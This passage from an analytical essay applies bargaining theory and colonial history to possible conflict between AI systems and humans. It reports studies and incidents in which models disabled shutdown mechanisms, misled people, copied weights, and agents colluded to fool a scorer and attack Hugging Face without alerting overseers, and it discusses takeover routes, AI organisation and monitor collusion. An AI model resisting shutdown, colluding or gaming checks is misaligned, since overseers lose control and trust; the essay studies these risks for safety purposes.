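The Basotho of southern Africa did much better. In the 1850s and 1860s, their king, Moshoeshoe, fought Boer settlers of the Orange Free State, who took much of his best farmland. He asked Britain for protection, and it annexed his country as Basutoland in 1868. The neighbouring Cape Colony soon took over the administration and in 1880 ordered the Basotho to hand in their guns. Many refused and fought. The Cape could not defeat them in the mountains, and the peace of 1881 let them keep their guns if they registered them and paid a fee. In 1884 the Cape gave the territory back to Britain. Basutoland was never made part of South Africa, and it became independent as Lesotho in 1966.

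The Basotho had guns, horses, mountains that were hard to invade, and leaders who could both fight and negotiate. They could also turn to an outside power that was stronger than their immediate enemy and had little wish to settle their land. In the bargaining model's terms, fighting them meant heavy losses for little gain. They kept those advantages after the agreement, which is probably why it lasted.

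Other leverage was temporary. In 1868 the Lakota obtained a treaty in which the United States closed forts on a road through their hunting grounds and recognised a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Six years later prospectors found gold there, which made the land worth fighting for. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains lists the 1877 surrender of the Black Hills among the agreements the United States obtained by manipulation. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

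### Why strong states' threats often fail

The Cherokee and the Māori king's supporters stopped selling land because they expected each concession to lead to another demand. Modern states behave similarly. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state threatened force unless another changed something. The target complied fully in 41.4 per cent of them. Threats succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target, and 59.6 per cent of the time when it did not. Nuclear states succeeded in 6 of 33 threats against non-nuclear states.

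These figures don't show that weakness helps. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that the data seem to make weakness an asset, contrary to centuries of experience. The pattern probably arises partly because a weak state is likely to threaten only when it expects to succeed, while a strong one can risk a threat that might fail. The data also exclude unspoken threats, so they miss every case in which a small state gave way before anyone threatened it.

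In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a target also thinks about its reputation, because if it gives in once, the stronger state may conclude that it will give in again. The stronger state could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return, but it tends to underestimate how much the target values its reputation. Suppose a small country holds territory worth 1 and expects 0.5 from a war. It should accept a single demand for 0.2 and keep 0.8. But if it expects two more demands of the same size, and each concession would leave it too weak to refuse the next, giving in would leave it with 0.4, so it should fight now.

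Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939 fits this pattern. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds that powerful states also make riskier demands because they have less to fear from war. Stalin expected an easy victory and moved little from his original terms. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland gave up more land than he had first asked for but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

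Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler account. A target may refuse a stronger state's demands because it expects that state to come back even if it complies, so complying would gain it nothing. They asked Americans to imagine a dispute with China, and varied China's power and whether it had shown restraint before. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable, and people were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the assurances.

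The public's answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how governments act, but the reasoning also applies to a dispute over an off-switch. Either side might refuse a modest request because it expected more to follow. An AI that became the stronger side would have no long record of restraint to point to.

### Conquest as a precedent for AI

Some writers on AI risk have used colonial history to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how small groups of Europeans gained control of much larger societies within a few years. When Hernán Cortés made his final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Native allies. An AI might likewise win by exploiting quarrels among humans. Kokotajlo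 says that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

How the Spanish treated those allies afterwards bears on whether a dominant AI would keep its word. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed them and broke treaties with them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests more hopefully that AIs might keep promises to humans to maintain a reputation for treating their friends fairly, though it adds that a reputation for terrible revenge on opponents can also be useful. The Tlaxcalans, the most important of the allies, fit both accounts. They came under Spanish rule but kept their own local government and some privileges for generations, while the Spanish continued to use them as soldiers and settlers elsewhere.

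Tasmania is a difficult case for Barnett's more optimistic comparison of humans who have lost their influence to hunter-gatherers, whom few people have a reason to attack. Aboriginal Tasmanians had no influence over the British government, and the colonists mainly wanted their land. Hunter-gatherers who are undisturbed today mostly live in places that nobody else has wanted enough to take.

None of these cases closely matches AI, because humans design and train AI systems and start with control over them. Māori could not choose the settlers' goals, test their intentions or switch them off. They could have tried to keep the settlers out in 1840, but many chiefs wanted trade, and rival tribes wanted guns to use against each other. Companies and governments that compete to use AI have similar reasons to adopt it. Power could also shift faster with AI, since settlers took 18 years to outnumber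 Māori and an AI could copy itself in far less time.

This history may also affect how an AI sees humans, because language models learn from a written record that includes the broken treaties. An AI that was weaker than humans and depended on their promises could find many cases in which people made promises to weaker groups and then withdrew them when they wanted something more.

Disease makes it harder to tell how much the conquerors' weapons or cunning contributed to their victories. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign. Kades cites an estimate that the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675, and reports that one epidemic in the 1630s left 2,000 of about 8,100 Mohawk alive. The Europeans did not plan these epidemics and could not have produced them. A conquest that depended on such luck is poor evidence that a small, clever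 group can usually defeat a large one. However, an AI might be able to make a disease deliberately.

The colonisers were also human, and they disagreed about what they were doing. Missionaries and reformers in Britain pressed to protect Indigenous peoples before the Treaty of Waitangi, and many Americans opposed Cherokee removal. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, activists who make it easier for an Indigenous group to resist reduce the settlers' violence and raise the price the settlers pay. Many copies of one AI might include no such dissenters. But an AI that developers had successfully trained to care about people might behave better than colonists who profited from disregarding Indigenous peoples.

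The famous cases are not a fair sample. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, while the Spanish expeditions that Native peoples drove out of Florida are much less well known. Spirling could study only nations that survived long enough to sign treaties, which excludes peoples whom settlers or disease destroyed first. Histories of conquest also rarely mention peoples who traded with stronger neighbours for centuries without a crisis. The record is therefore a poor guide to how often a much stronger party spares a weaker one, though it is more useful for studying how agreements between them fail.

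## Whether AI and humanity can be treated as single actors

The bargaining model treats each party as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of preferences that bears the consequences of its own choices. It therefore leaves out failures like the United States' inability to keep its own settlers behind a boundary it had promised the Cherokee. Fearon acknowledged in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, but found the phrase cumbersome.

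The case for peace depends heavily on the assumption that AI and humanity each act as a single actor. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war, so it gives decision-makers a reason to settle only if they bear those losses themselves. A settlement within the range prevents war only if everyone who could start a war accepts it, and it lasts only as long as their successors accept it too.

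### Leaders who gain from wars that others pay for

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) study leaders whose interests differ from their country's. They define political bias as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would get 6 per cent of the gains and bear 2 per cent of the losses has a bias of 3.

In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 from the loser.

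1. Each country expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. A leader with no bias (a ratio of 1) therefore sees war as a loss of 10 and would pay up to 10 to avoid it.
2. A leader with a bias of B compares gains of 20B with losses of 30, and so wants war if B is above 1.5.
3. A leader with a bias of 3 sees a net gain of 60 − 30 = 30. This leader also counts any payment three times over, so a payment of 10 is just enough to buy peace.
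4. If both leaders have a bias of 3, each will keep the peace only if the other one pays. They go to war.

These leaders have no secrets, agree about each side's odds of winning and can trust each other's promises, so none of Fearon's explanations applies. If neither leader is biased and promises are binding, some payment can always prevent war.

A country's citizens might still want a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. But this is risky if the citizens choose their leader before they know what is at stake. If the winner could take 60 instead of 40, the same leader would demand almost 17. The neighbour would still pay no more than 10, so the two countries would go to war. Humans could make this mistake with an AI by choosing a hardline negotiator, or by training another AI to bargain hard for them.

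Goldstein leaves special interests out of his analysis because the motives of future leaders are hard to predict. But we already know something about the incentives of AI companies. Suppose a company would get a tenth of the gains from forcing an AI to accept retraining, but would suffer only a thousandth of the damage if the AI fought back. Its bias, the ratio of these two shares, would be 100. The bias would be much smaller in a war that threatened everyone, since the company's executives would be in as much danger as anyone else. A company's interests could also make it too slow to shut down a profitable system.

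### Insiders who can wreck a deal

Wars can also start without a decision by either leader. In the 1750s, as Baliga and Sjöström recount, the British and French governments sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts there to support their claims to it. Neither wanted a war, but local commanders acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, the two forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. The 1962 war between China and India grew out of similar incidents along a frontier that the two countries had never jointly marked.

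A human government that had made peace with an AI would have to control many more people than a few frontier commanders. An engineer might retrain a protected system, or a group that hated the agreement might attack a data centre. If the AI could not tell whether the government had ordered the attack, it might respond as if the whole agreement had failed. If a deal depends on ten parties, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten will keep it is about 60 per cent.

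Governments and company owners also change, and a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. If each new government had a 90 per cent chance of honouring a promise to an AI, the promise would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five changes of government. This risk would matter a great deal to an AI that planned decades ahead, but much less to one that expected its developer to replace it within the year.

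### Who could promise anything for humanity

No existing body could make a binding agreement with an AI on behalf of all humans. Treaties generally bind only the states that join them, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its decisions. Governments could negotiate for their own countries, but private companies build and run most AI systems.

Companies in the United States, China and France have released powerful models with weights that anyone can download. Someone with a copy and enough computing power can run or retrain the model without asking its developer. A promise that nobody would change such a model's goals would therefore have to bind thousands of people, some of whom the developer could not identify. A promise not to delete the model would be easy to believe, though, because no company or government could find and destroy every copy.

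Companies can sometimes act together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 of them, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that the world had a "limited window" to prepare for worse AI-powered cyberattacks. But signing a warning is much easier than keeping an agreement that requires each company to give something up even though its competitors might cheat.

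A useful settlement might not need everyone to agree. An AI that wanted computing power and protection from attack could get most of this from a few governments and the owners of the largest data centres. That would make peace easier to reach, but the people left out could do badly.

### Humans who settle at others' expense

Mohseni proves that humans keep leverage over an AI only if they control something it cannot get from anyone else. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the supply.

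Suppose chips are worth 20 to an AI, and either of two countries could supply all of them. If one country asks for 10, the other can offer the same chips for 9. They keep undercutting each other until neither gains anything by selling. If the two countries bargained together, they could hold out for a large part of the 20, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

Mohseni also computed an example in which a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI is highly aligned. Average welfare can be higher than before AI even while most people are worse off. Mohseni compares this to states that rely little on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

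This complicates proposals to keep AI safe by controlling chips and data centres. Such control preserves leverage, but the leverage belongs to whoever holds the chips. The elite in this example could make a lasting peace with the AI and leave most of humanity with very little. That would count as a success in the bargaining model if the elite were treated as "humanity".

### Copies, different models and later versions

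The AI side may be just as divided. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. These copies start with the same goals but aren't necessarily on the same side. If they all want the same thing to happen in the world, it doesn't matter to them which copy brings it about. But if each wants a high score for itself, they may be rivals, like two people who both want to be president.

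Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or different AIs run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. Humans would then lose the benefit of having several AIs compete for their cooperation.

AIs from different developers have more reason to disagree, because they may serve people who disagree. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its own user would not prevent conflict between AIs whose users had opposing interests. They also distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Miscoordination might make a rebellion fail, but collusion would be dangerous if humans were relying on one AI to report another.

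An agreement would also have to outlast the AI that made it, since its replacement might have different goals. Humans would be negotiating with a party whose leadership changed every few months, mostly through humans' own decisions.

### How AI systems might organise

Goldstein responds to the objection that AIs could not fight a war without a government by describing how they might form one. They could begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool resources for things that benefit all AIs, such as research into AI capabilities. They could make joint decisions by voting online. Later they might fund police forces to protect AIs from humans and rogue AIs, and eventually collect taxes by threatening force. Large corporations run by AIs could be another route to a government if they controlled enough resources and protected the interests of AIs generally.

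This resembles the slow growth of a human state, and humans would probably notice much of it, since strikes are public and taxes would leave payment records. Goldstein's other answer is more worrying because it requires less organisation. AIs living under human governments could fight a civil war, much as one ethnic group might fight another in the same country. Civil wars account for most wars and most casualties. A state with weak institutions would be especially vulnerable, and a victory there could give the AIs a state of their own.

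Goldstein applies the same bargaining analysis however the AIs are organised. The analysis explains how wars start more convincingly than how they end. Scattered systems can do a lot of damage without a leader, but nobody can then accept terms for all of them or make them stop, so fighting may require less organisation than making peace.

Civil wars also have their own commitment problem. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that must promise rebels a large permanent share of the country's resources to avoid a war. If the rebels expect the government to recover its strength, they will not believe the promise. AIs that had temporarily crippled a government's networks could be in the rebels' position. If they stopped fighting, they might have to return to running on computers that their former enemies controlled.

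### Evidence that models help one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether eight AI models from six companies in the United States and China would protect another model from shutdown. The researchers told them that the other model existed and how it had behaved, but never told them to protect it. All eight sometimes acted to save it, for example by giving misleading information, disabling the shutdown mechanism or trying to copy its weights to another server. They did this even for models that had been uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

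Fortune (2026) reported in April that the researchers thought the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations have different implications for a conflict with humans. When other researchers replaced the threatened model with a human employee who might be fired, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against the solidarity explanation, but a model that disables a shutdown mechanism out of a general aversion to harm still weakens human control.

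A real incident in July 2026 involved many more agents. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

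The agents came from more than one model, so their coordination cannot be explained only by identical copies thinking alike. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, some of which passed work further down. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others pressed agents with little remaining computing budget to do the same. These recruits had almost nothing to lose, much like a leader who would not suffer from a war. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI's agents had coordinated like this before. Fortune (2026) reported in August that agents had left notes for one another during training in May.

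This shows that AI agents can organise within days, with none of the institutions that Goldstein describes. It is weaker evidence that they would unite against humanity. These agents shared an interest in beating the same test, and where Wijk and colleagues saw them reason about falsifying records, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes.

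The agents could also restrain one another to some extent. When one proposed using stolen access to contact a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first agent obeyed. A group that can enforce a rule on its members might be able to keep an agreement with outsiders. But coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. And by the morning of 12 July, less than four days after the first message, the runs of all the main coordinators that the investigators had identified were over, so none of them would have been left to keep a deal with OpenAI.

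### Which AIs spread

Even if most AIs kept an agreement with humans, the AIs that broke it might gradually replace those that kept it. Mohseni models a population in which AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share of their resources, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors sometimes catch a misaligned variant and take part of what it has. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

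Suppose aligned AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, and monitors take a quarter of the resources of any misaligned AI they catch. If they catch 30 per cent of misaligned AIs, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. This is less than 0.1, so misaligned AIs keep more than aligned ones and spread. If they catch half, the expected penalty is 0.125 and misaligned AIs die out. More generous AIs need more protection, so if aligned AIs left humans three-tenths, even catching every misaligned AI would not be enough without a harsher penalty.

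If the monitors are themselves AIs, misaligned monitors might not report other misaligned AIs. In the model, detection then falls as misaligned AIs become more common. If monitors catch half of misaligned AIs when they are very rare, the penalty drops below 0.1 once misaligned AIs make up more than a fifth of the population. Misaligned AIs die out when their share is below a fifth and take over when it is above. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

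A single very generous AI would not solve the problem, because each AI that cares about humans would prefer that another AI provide for them, and AIs that give less grow faster. Mohseni shows that if any AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to the pre-AI baseline or below.

All of this assumes that AIs spread by keeping resources. At present they spread mostly because developers copy them and customers choose them, which is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Mohseni counts being retired by a developer or losing customers as a penalty. If people can recognise misaligned variants, these penalties could be severe enough to keep them rare. The penalties would be much weaker against a model that anyone could download, because its developer could not retire copies on other people's computers.

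### Whether division makes war more or less likely

Division among AIs should make a secret rebellion harder, because one informer could expose it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of warning humans, the chance that none would do so would be only about 0.2 per cent. Yet none of OpenAI's agents warned humans. Agents with similar training may all make the same choice for the same reasons, whether to stay loyal or to join in, so 1,200 of them offer much less protection than 1,200 people would. Humans would be safer if they relied on systems with different training and gave AIs an easy way to report problems.

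Divided AIs might also form alliances with humans. Baliga and Sjöström note that alliances can deter aggression but can also be offensive and destabilising. Jackson and Morelli found that when small differences in power decide who wins, countries can have strong incentives to form alliances, but whatever alliances they form, some group could generally gain by abandoning them.

Suppose humans and two AIs are equally strong, and any two of them can defeat the third. If humans and the first AI agree to split everything equally, the second AI gets nothing, so it can offer the first AI 60 per cent to change sides. Humans would then get nothing, so they can offer the second AI 70 per cent to join them instead. Whether humans did well or lost everything would depend on which alliance formed. Humans would also find it hard to keep an AI ally that no longer needed them.

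Division mostly makes a settlement harder, since it has to satisfy more parties and more of them could break it. But humans could make separate agreements with different AIs, so that one failure would not end them all. They would then need to know which AI had broken its agreement. This is difficult when many identical copies are running, and an AI that wanted a war could try to frame another. AIs that benefited from peace would have reason to help identify the violator, and they might be better at it than humans.
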